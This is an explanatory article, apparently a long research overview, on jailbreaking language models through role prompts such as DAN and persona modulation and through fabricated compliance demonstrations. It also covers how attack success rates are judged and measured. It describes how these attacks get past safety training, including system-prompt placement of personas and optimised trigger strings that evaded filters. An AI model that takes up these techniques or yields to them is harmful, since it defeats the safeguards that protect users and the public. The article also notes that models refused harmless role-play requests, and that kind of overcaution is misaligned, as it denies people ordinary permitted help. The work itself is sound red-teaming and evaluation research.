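# Jailbreaking language models with role prompts and examples of harmful compliance

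## What are role-prompt and demonstration attacks on a language model?

Role-prompt attacks and demonstration attacks are two kinds of jailbreak, which are inputs that get a language model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. In a role-prompt attack, the prompt assigns the model a character who would answer the request. In a demonstration attack, the prompt contains examples of an assistant answering other forbidden requests, followed by the real request. Both attacks require only written text and leave the model itself unchanged.

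Some people write jailbreaks to get harmful content. Researchers and AI companies write them for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. A company that finds a working attack can train the next version of its model to resist it. The history of jailbreaking is largely a cycle of attacks, patches and new attacks.

### What a model does with a prompt

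A language model predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The starting sequence is the prompt. Developers first train the model on a large, varied body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions.

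Chat products divide the prompt into turns. The system turn holds standing instructions from whoever runs the product, such as what tone to take or which subjects to avoid. User turns hold what the person types, and assistant turns hold the model's replies. Special markers separate the turns, but the model processes them as a single sequence and produces each new reply by continuing from the start of the next assistant turn. It has no separate record of its earlier replies, so if an assistant turn contains words the model never produced, little except the words themselves could reveal that.

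Safety training is further fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse requests its developer's policy forbids. It works well against plain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent 32 harmful requests from the red-teaming material of OpenAI and Anthropic, unaltered, to the two companies' leading models of the time. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to one, and Claude v1.3 to none. The researchers then tried 28 attacks on each request, and for every request, at least one worked on each model.

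Those models are long out of date, but jailbreaks still draw more unsafe responses from newer ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks. The models gave unsafe responses to about 11% of plain requests and about 19% of the same requests in jailbroken form.

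### The two families, in rhyme

A harmless goal shows the structure of both attacks. Suppose someone wants a model that normally answers in prose to answer only in rhyme.

A prompt can usually get a capable model to rhyme by giving it a role or by showing it examples. A role prompt might tell the model that it is a court poet who has sworn never to speak prose, perhaps add a scene with a bored king, and then ask at what temperature water boils. A demonstration prompt can ask the same question without mentioning poetry. It first shows three short exchanges in which a user asks how to proof bread, why the moon has phases and when to prune roses, and the assistant answers each time in a couplet.

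Both attacks try to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. A role-prompt attack asks the model to play a character who is not bound by the developer's rules. A demonstration attack shows the model examples in which an assistant answers such requests. Each example is called a harmful compliance demonstration and counts as one "shot".

The examples work through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or behaviour from examples in the prompt. Its weights don't change, so the effect ends with the conversation. Given the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) and a new input x, the model infers how the y's follow from the x's and produces a matching y. Developers and users rely on this every day, for instance when they show a model a few customer complaints sorted by hand and have it sort others.

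Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, used this ability against safety training and named the result the in-context attack. They observed that the examples need not concern the same subject as the final request. Just as a model shown couplets about bread and roses will answer a question about boiling water in a couplet, a model shown examples of compliance carries the willingness to answer over to a new subject. An attacker can therefore write one set of examples and reuse it for many requests. The in-context attack uses a handful of demonstrations, and many-shot jailbreaking uses up to hundreds.

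So a role prompt describes the behaviour that the attacker wants, while demonstrations exhibit it. Nothing stops an attacker from using both at once.

### Why text alone can undo training

A paragraph of text can defeat training that took a company months. *Jailbroken* attributes this to two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and most later work starts from that explanation.

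Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak creates a situation in which refusing means doing badly at the first two. One simple attack in the paper tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful opening. The instruction looks harmless, and the model has been trained to follow harmless instructions. Once it has written the opening, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation based on its pretraining text, so it goes on to answer the request. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the opening with a bare greeting. On GPT-4, the attack then succeeded on two of the 32 requests instead of seven. The numbers are small, but the difference fits the explanation.

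Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt explain role prompts the same way. Their example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a persona that ChatGPT users shared on social media. The prompt's dense instructions for playing the character exploit the model's training to follow instructions, and the label with the character's name at the start of each reply exploits its training to predict text.

Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pretraining and answered 34% of the harmful requests encoded in it. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% because it could not read the requests, and 91% of its responses were too muddled to classify.

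Demonstrations also fit this scheme, though the paper does not work through this case. After a series of exchanges in which the assistant complied, the most likely continuation is that it complies again, so the goal of predicting text conflicts with the goal of safety. A prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges is also unusual, and safety training may barely have covered prompts like it.

Role prompts bear out what the scheme predicts about patching. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, while other kinds of attack still worked. The training had apparently taught the model to recognise a style of prompt, which is useful but much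 narrower than recognising a harmful request. Something similar may still happen. In the MLCommons tests, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken requests than to plain ones, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues list refusals triggered by the jailbreak's style among the possible reasons.

The *Jailbroken* paper also argues that scale will not fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, whatever the model's size, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. I give this argument less weight for role prompts than for encodings.

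The role prompt worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and 97% with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 extensive safety training, so its greater resistance could come from its size, its training, or both.

The two failure modes remain hypotheses. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt could not examine the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm them only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair "a prominent hypothesis" and said that the reasons safeguards fail were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea of gaps in safety training to combinations of techniques. A model that resists each technique alone may fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

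### Where they sit among other jailbreaks

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. The classification draws on earlier ones and on a red-teaming exercise in Rome, in which 48 students attacked a small Italian-English model and produced 1,364 conversations.

| Family | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Assigns a role, or wraps the request in a story, a game or a research project |
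| Data poisoning | Manipulates the conversation with examples of compliance, false premises or gradual escalation over several turns |
| Persuasion | Appeals to evidence, authority, emotion or urgency, or applies threats |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the request through ciphers, odd spellings or less common languages |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules |
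| Cognitive overload | Buries the request among distracting tasks or in a very long prompt |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is running in a special unrestricted mode |

Role prompts belong to the impersonation family. Demonstrations fall under "data poisoning", a confusing name because the term more often means tampering with a model's training data, and these attacks involve no training. Optimised triggers, which are strings of text found by computer search that switch off refusals, have their own category outside the seven because they are distinguished by how they are found.

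These categories overlap. Most of the Rome conversations carried several labels, and the DAN persona counts as both fiction and goal conflict. Categories of techniques also need not correspond to categories of causes. Giarrusso and colleagues match competing objectives to the goal-conflict family alone, whereas *Jailbroken* finds the same cause behind role prompts.

MLCommons needed a stricter classification, because a benchmark has to count each attack once. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into four families and gives each attack one place according to its dominant mechanism. The drawback is that it leaves out blends with no dominant mechanism and attacks that unfold over several turns. The scheme also separates the attack (the technique) from the hazard (the kind of harm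 in the answer), so the same role prompt can be used for a request about weapons or one about fraud. When MLCommons ran its benchmark on this scheme, role-play and template attacks were among the most effective.

### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can see and change. The usual one for role-prompt and demonstration attacks is black-box access, in which the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights. *Jailbroken* limits the attacker to a chat interface, where they can try new wordings after seeing the replies but cannot edit the system prompt or the message history. The MLCommons benchmark allows only one prompt and one response.

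An attacker's options for demonstrations depend on how much of the message history they control. Someone using a chat window controls only the user turns, and the assistant turns contain what the model really said. A programmer who reaches the model through an API, the interface that lets other software call it, usually sends the whole conversation with each request, and so can insert assistant replies that the model never gave. A chat user can still paste invented exchanges into a single message, but the model then receives them as a user's transcript instead of what looks like its own past behaviour. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can fill in every turn and can also retrain the model.

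API customers can usually write the system prompt as well as user messages, and a role prompt's success can depend on where it is placed. In the 2023 tests, one villainous persona from a jailbreak-sharing website failed on all 32 requests when sent to GPT-4 as a user message, but succeeded on 53% of them when placed in the system prompt. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt noted that the system-prompt test went beyond their threat model.

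## How is it decided that an attack has succeeded?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a specified judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Researchers also choose which requests to send, how often to repeat each one and whether to count responses or requests. Any of these choices can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the model and the attack stay the same.

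### Refusal, harmful compliance and non-answers

A model may respond to a jailbreak by refusing or by producing harmful content, but many responses do neither. The model may change the subject, offer generalities, write gibberish or mistake the task for a different one. In the 2023 *Jailbroken* tests, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered Base64 requests with muddled replies that would be of little use to an attacker.

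Role prompts produce a distinctive kind of non-answer, in which the model plays the character enthusiastically but provides nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) gives an example in which the model cackles over the request, promises to help, and then repeats the question in fragments. A GPT-4 judge and OpenAI's moderation tool both scored that response as a complete success.

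The refusal rate and the attack success rate may not add up to 100%, because some responses are non-answers. Suppose a model refuses 40 requests out of 100, gives harmful answers to 10 and gives non-answers to 50. Its refusal rate is 40%, but its attack success rate is 10% if the judge counts only harmful answers as successes and 60% if it counts every non-refusal.

The boundaries between outcomes are also unclear. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate responses on five levels: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. They counted everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. A stricter reader could count a heavily hedged, incomplete answer as a non-answer, which would lower the success rate.

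### Ways to score a response

The method that needs the least computation searches each response for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology or a statement that the model can't help, and counts a success when it finds none. It is fast and anyone can repeat it. But it also counts non-answers as successes, along with refusals that use none of the listed phrases. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared phrase matching with a model judge on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that phrase matching overestimated success.

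A refusal classifier, a model fine-tuned on labelled responses, can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording, but it puts harmful compliance and non-answers in the same class. Other classifiers learn to recognise harmful content instead, which separates the two, provided the responses resemble their training data.

A third method has a general-purpose language model grade the response according to instructions, which matter a great deal. Some judges are given the request and the response, and assess whether the response fulfils the request. Others are given only the response and a category of harm, and assess whether the text contains that kind of harmful content. A villain's rant could count as a successful attack under the second test but not the first.

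Graded scores replace the yes-or-no verdict with a scale. StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built, has a judge model decide whether the response is a refusal and rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a non-answer with the lowest rating on both counts. Some researchers then call anything above 0.5 a success, which turns the scale back into a yes-or-no verdict.

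Researchers check all the automatic methods against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on 1,361 responses, each rated by five people. Human labels can also measure different things. StrongREJECT measures how useful a response would be to an attacker, while Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the model was willing to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

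Souly and colleagues used their 1,361 labelled responses to compare nine automatic evaluators, with scores from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching scored responses 0.48 higher than people did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated highest tended to be ones that people rated low. The two StrongREJECT evaluators and the HarmBench classifier had almost no average bias, and their rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 with the human ranking.

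### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They sent each model 50 harmful requests and scored the results with phrase matching, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3-30B judge that followed the StrongREJECT criteria. These are the rates for four of the attacks, and for the same requests with no attack, over all 150 combinations of request and model:

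| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| In-context attack with 20 demonstrations | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight attacks under phrase matching and last under the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, because the model had treated translation as the task. Phrase matching counts these responses as successes since they contain no refusal, even though they don't help with the request.

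The trained classifier counted far more successes than the model judge for the translation attack but none for the fiction attack, so it isn't consistently more lenient or more strict. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so we can't tell from the data which was right about the fiction attack.

Phrase matching can also miss successes. On Vicuna, the in-context attack produced one response to each of 50 requests. The model judge counted 22 of these responses as successful, while phrase matching counted 20, so at least two responses that the model judge counted as successful must have contained a refusal phrase.

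Some of the attacks produced several responses per request, and each scoring procedure chose among them in its own way, which may explain part of the gap for the translation attack. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, avoids this problem by giving four judges the same 596 responses, each labelled by three people. The HarmBench classifier found 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The other three judges, small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction, were usually right when they flagged a response, but they found only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful ones.

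Gao's figures imply that people judged about 45% of the 596 responses harmful. They also imply success rates of about 53% with the classifier as judge and 36%, 8% and 3% with the three model judges. Gao did not tune the grading instruction, and the largest of the three models had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger judge with better instructions might be much more accurate.

### What StrongREJECT and HarmBench were built to fix

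By early 2024, many papers claimed success rates near 100%, each using its own requests and judge. Souly and colleagues began by trying to reproduce a claim by Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. They found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent, including one whose opening lines had looked like dangerous instructions.

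The StrongREJECT paper criticizes the requests used in earlier tests as well as the judges. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions. Other sets contain questions that no one could answer, or questions that models answer without any jailbreak, such as one about cannabis edibles. StrongREJECT's own set has 313 requests in six categories that all the major developers prohibit. Each has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour, so publishing a model's response reveals little new information.

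Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed *HarmBench* for broad coverage, comparable results and robust scoring, and launched it with tests of 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), HarmBench classifies its requests by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form (standard requests, requests with accompanying context, requests for copyrighted text, and requests that involve images). HarmBench also supplies a classifier, fine-tuned to imitate human judgement, so that different laboratories can score responses in the same way.

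Both benchmarks improved on phrase matching, but a judge that agrees with people on one set of responses may not agree with them on another. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 responses that one of the StrongREJECT evaluators had flagged as harmful, from five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. People agreed that 1,437 of them were harmful. The paper reports this as 78%, but its counts give 22%. On a balanced selection from these responses, four other judges were right little more than half the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but Gao measured it at 90% on the benchmark's own validation set.

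The comparison is harder for the judges than ordinary use would be, because Schwinn and colleagues kept only flagged responses and so left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Their sample still contains the cases that determine a success rate, since every reported success is a response that some judge flagged.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

Researchers can adjust the success rate a judge reports if they know its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so researchers can calculate recall from precision and the F1 score.

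Take the 42.5% success rate on GPT-4 that Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, reported for automatically written role prompts. They checked their judge, which was also GPT-4, against their own labels and found a precision of 91% and an F1 score of 76%. The recall is then

0.76 × 0.91 / (2 × 0.91 − 0.76) ≈ 0.65

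Out of 1,000 responses, the judge flags 425. About 387 of those are harmful, because 91% of its flags are correct. The judge catches only 65% of all harmful responses, so the total is about 595, or 59.5% of responses.

Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision alone, which gives 39% here. This removes false alarms but doesn't count the harmful responses the judge missed, so it suits judges that flag too much but gives a misleadingly low rate when a judge flags too little.

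The estimate of 59% holds only if the judge makes the same errors on the attack responses as it made on the sample used to check it. That sample had 300 responses, of which 120 were harmful. Given sampling error alone, the true recall could be anywhere from about 57% to 74%, which would put the corrected rate between roughly 52% and 67%. The sample also mixed responses to role prompts with responses to plain requests. Precision depends on the mix, because a sample with a larger share of harmful responses has fewer harmless ones that the judge could mislabel as harmful.

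A judge prompt of the same design, known as PICT, erred in the opposite direction when Souly and colleagues tested it on their own set of responses, scoring them 0.23 higher on average than people did. In the other study, this kind of judge missed a third of the harmful responses. The two studies used different attacks, requests and definitions of harm, any of which could explain the reversal. Correcting the reported rate in the wrong direction would make it less accurate, so the 59% is best taken as an illustration of how large the error could be.

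### Requests, attempts and denominators

The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of judge. The requests in AdvBench ask openly for something harmful, while Shah and colleagues use mild questions, such as how someone might spread their views widely, and rely on the role prompt to make the answers harmful. A model can answer such questions harmlessly without refusing. The judge flagged only 0.23% of GPT-4's answers without the role prompt, but GPT-4 may not have refused the rest. Some of the rise to 42.5% with the role prompt may therefore come from harmful answers to questions GPT-4 would have answered anyway.

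Repeated attempts also raise the rate. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues saw this effect without any jailbreak. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, at the default randomness setting of a popular tool for running models. In the single-response test, none of the model's answers had counted as successful under any of the three judges. After 100 tries, every request had at least one response that passed phrase matching, and 50% had one that passed the model judge. An informal check by hand put the latter figure at about 42%.

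The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. If half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1%, but 90 attempts break only about 42% of the requests, and no number of attempts will break more than half. Halder and colleagues modelled this mathematically by giving each request its own probability of a safe answer. When the hardest requests are almost certain to get a safe answer, the share still unbroken falls slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. Optimised triggers can make it fall exponentially on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B. Their experiments did not cover role prompts or demonstrations.

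More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will, after 100 harmless responses to each request, count the attack as successful on about 63% of the requests. Schwinn and colleagues found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that makes many small random changes to a request and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

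Comparisons between attacks are also less reliable when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed the fiction attack one response per request and an attack that rewrites the request up to 25. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for fiction. When they allowed both attacks up to five responses, fiction succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. The second test also let the rewriting attack run fewer separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

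Finally, the success rate depends on what researchers divide by. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the number of requests and count a request as successful if any response to it succeeds. Shah and colleagues divide by the number of responses, 1,935 for each model. If an attacker sends ten requests ten times each and gets one harmful answer to each request, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 10%. Leaving non-answers out of the denominator also raises the rate. In the earlier example of 40 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 50 non-answers, the rate would rise from 10% to 20%.

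### Whether jailbroken models keep their capabilities

Even a specific and confident answer may be wrong. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, and tested 37 jailbreaks in two ways that avoided refusals. They sent forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and sent GPT-4o harmless exam questions in jailbroken form. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower the quality of the answers most. This helps explain why phrase matching had overstated success, since a jailbroken model could answer without refusing but answer badly.

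The loss in accuracy after a jailbreak, which researchers call the jailbreak tax, depends on the attack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found almost none for many-shot jailbreaking, but over 90% for some attacks in which another model rewrites the request.

How much accuracy a model loses when jailbroken also depends on the model. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They used multiple-choice biology questions, which have known answers, and kept each jailbreak's best result from ten ways of asking. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

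Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and much of the improvement came from stronger models decoding ciphers that weaker ones could not. For attacks that used role play and similar techniques, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% from there on. The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the benchmark that demanded the most and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least.

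These results suggest that an attack that overcomes a strong model's refusal will often get a competent answer, so the findings from 2024 probably understate the danger of a non-refusal today. They don't show how often such attacks get a harmful answer, because Zhu and colleagues measured the quality of answers to harmless questions, and they did so for a single family of models. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, most jailbreaks rarely got past the filters that Anthropic ran alongside three of the models. One jailbreak, which puts a string of text found by computer search before the request, got past the filters 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The results may also differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance under the jailbreaks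 they tried.

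## How does assigning a role lead a model to answer what it would refuse?

The first role prompts to spread widely came from ordinary users. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by early January 2023 people on Reddit were sharing the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompt. It repeatedly describes a character who has broken free of OpenAI's rules. Some versions add a game in which the character loses points for every refusal.

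### "Do Anything Now" and its descendants

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how these prompts spread by collecting 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from the users' own labels. Most jailbreak writers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% posted only one, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

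The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. The earliest and most widespread family consists of DAN and its close variants. Later families use other techniques, such as claiming that the model is in a special developer mode, setting the conversation in a fictional world, or creating two characters, the second of whom contradicts the first. One family that combined several techniques averaged 934 tokens per prompt, compared with 426 for the DAN family. Across the tested prompts, the correlation between length and success was 0.16, which could easily be chance.

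When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks fell close to harmless prompts about games, players and stories. People often ask chatbots to play characters, so a filter that looks for role play would also flag many innocent users.

To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest families. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted, and asked each combination five times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the question, so a general description of the topic didn't count. On the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one more than 99% of the time.

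Those averages overstate the prompts' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions and GPT-4 answered 44.2% without any jailbreak. Nearly half of those answers were to questions about political campaigning, law or personal finance, which OpenAI restricted but the models usually answered. The effect is clearer for illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the questions without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

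Some roles even made models refuse requests they would otherwise answer. On Google's PaLM 2, the average jailbreak raised the success rate by less than three percentage points overall and lowered it for political campaigning, legal opinions and financial advice. Shen and colleagues found an explanation in GPT-3.5's answers. The model wrote a set of campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when playing a character designed for erotic chat because the character was not meant for that task.

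The researchers then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, an attacker who used a typical shared jailbreak did much worse than someone who simply asked the question. The model had not become stricter about plain questions, so OpenAI's changes seem to have targeted the jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues checked this by putting harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into prompts that had stopped working, and the model refused those questions too. Claude v1.3 had also refused a harmless role-play request in the *Jailbroken* tests.

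A defence that recognises particular prompts is easy to get around by changing them. Rewording the jailbreaks, or adding typing errors, raised the average success rate on the November version from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to as high as 85.7%. Even so, the average reworded jailbreak succeeded slightly less often than a plain question.

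The DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, and Shah and colleagues noted that it had by then gone through 11 versions, each a response to a patch. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested one of its descendants on later models, using a prompt from GPTFuzzer, a program that mixes and improves jailbreaks written by people. On the 520 AdvBench requests, the prompt raised the success rate from 3.7% to 10.4% on GPT-4o and from 4.8% to 10.2% on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both rates are far below the near-certain success of early 2023.

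None of these tests covers the leading models of 2026. The best prompts of 2023 are probably much less effective now, because they are public and developers have had three years to train models against them. But role play was still among the most effective kinds of attack in the 2026 MLCommons benchmark, which used newer prompts on open-weight models.

### A character chosen for the question

DAN is a general-purpose character that users asked any question they liked. Shah and colleagues instead chose a different character for each subject, an approach they call persona modulation. They started with a kind of harm, such as disinformation, and a mild question related to it, such as how to spread an opinion widely. Then they looked for a character who would answer that question harmfully, in this case an aggressive propagandist.

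A harmful role can turn a neutral question into a request for harmful advice. An ordinary assistant would answer the question with ordinary advice, but a model playing a propagandist will recommend propaganda. The user therefore doesn't need to make an openly harmful request once the model has accepted the role. Shah and colleagues found that models of the time usually declined such roles unless the prompt was carefully written.

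The researchers took between one and four hours to write such a prompt by hand. They cut this to seconds by having GPT-4 invent the characters and write the prompts, but did not publish the details. GPT-3.5 generally failed at the same task, so the method seems to need a capable model to write the prompts as well as a susceptible target model.

The experiment covered 43 kinds of harm that AI companies prohibit, with one question for each. GPT-4 wrote 5 personas per question and 3 prompts per persona, and each target model responded to each prompt 3 times. Each model therefore gave 45 responses per kind of harm and 1,935 in total. For comparison, the researchers also asked each question 20 times without a persona. A GPT-4 judge decided which responses were harmful.

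With personas, the share of harmful responses rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model. One sentence in the paper swaps the Claude and Vicuna results, but its table and abstract agree on the figures here. The baselines rest on very few harmful responses. Of each model's 860 responses without a persona, the judge flagged about two for GPT-4, two for Vicuna and 12 for Claude 2.

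Claude 2's high rate, which made it the most vulnerable of the three models, is also surprising because its persona was in a position that is usually less effective. GPT-4 and Vicuna received the persona in the system prompt, but Claude 2 had no system prompt, so the researchers put the persona in the user's message. When Zhang and colleagues tested 35 personas in different positions on GPT-4o-mini, the most effective one lowered refusals of harmful requests to 47.5% when placed in the system prompt, 62.7% at the start of the user's message and 84.8% at the end. On GPT-4o the position made almost no difference, because none of the 35 lowered refusals below 93%.

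The results also varied widely by subject. Averaged over the three models, 96% of the responses on xenophobia were harmful, as were 83% on disinformation and 81% on sexism, but only 10% on computer malware and 3% on theft. The judge only had to find harmful content of the right kind somewhere in the response, and a character can express a bigoted opinion with attitude alone, whereas useful malware takes technical detail that a personality doesn't supply. The pattern has exceptions, including tax evasion at 67% and insider trading at 71%. Each subject also had only one question, so some of the variation surely comes from how GPT-4 happened to word it.

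Attackers can also assign roles to the models that write a jailbreak. *GUARD* (2024) describes a system in which four language models share this work. The first turns a written guideline into questions that would violate it, the second invents a scenario for the target model to play, the third scores the target's response, and the fourth suggests changes until the scenario works. A later version, *GUARD* (2025), tests whether a model keeps to its guidelines. It first asks each question directly, then looks for scenarios in which a model that answered properly stops doing so.

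That is a sensible way to test a written policy, since the guidelines determine what to ask. But the 2025 version counts an attempt as successful if the answer is opposite in meaning to the proper one, and its examples are cheerful words of agreement. An answer that opens this way can go on to be harmful or useless, and the difference matters especially for role prompts.

### What a role removes

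Zhang and colleagues produced the clearest evidence of that difference. They wanted a persona that would work with any request, so it couldn't refer to a particular one. They began with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films and had GPT-4o remove the names and backstories, leaving only personality traits. They then ran a genetic algorithm for 40 rounds. In each round, a language model merged some descriptions and rewrote others, and the algorithm kept the 35 that produced the fewest refusals.

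Most of the winning personas, on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, told the model to be playful and to make jokes at its own expense. Unlike DAN, none of the winning personas mentioned rules, harm or freedom from restrictions.

The researchers then tested the best persona for each model on the AdvBench requests. A classifier counted refusals, and GPT-4o-mini judged separately whether each response contained harmful content and how harmful it was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They checked 100 of its yes-or-no verdicts by hand and agreed with 95. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini as the target:

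| What the model received | Refused | Judged harmful | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 98.7% | 4.8% | 1.10 |
| Evolved persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.22 |
| Persuasion attack | 59.8% | 48.1% | 3.10 |
| Persona and persuasion attack | 0.8% | 68.1% | 3.13 |

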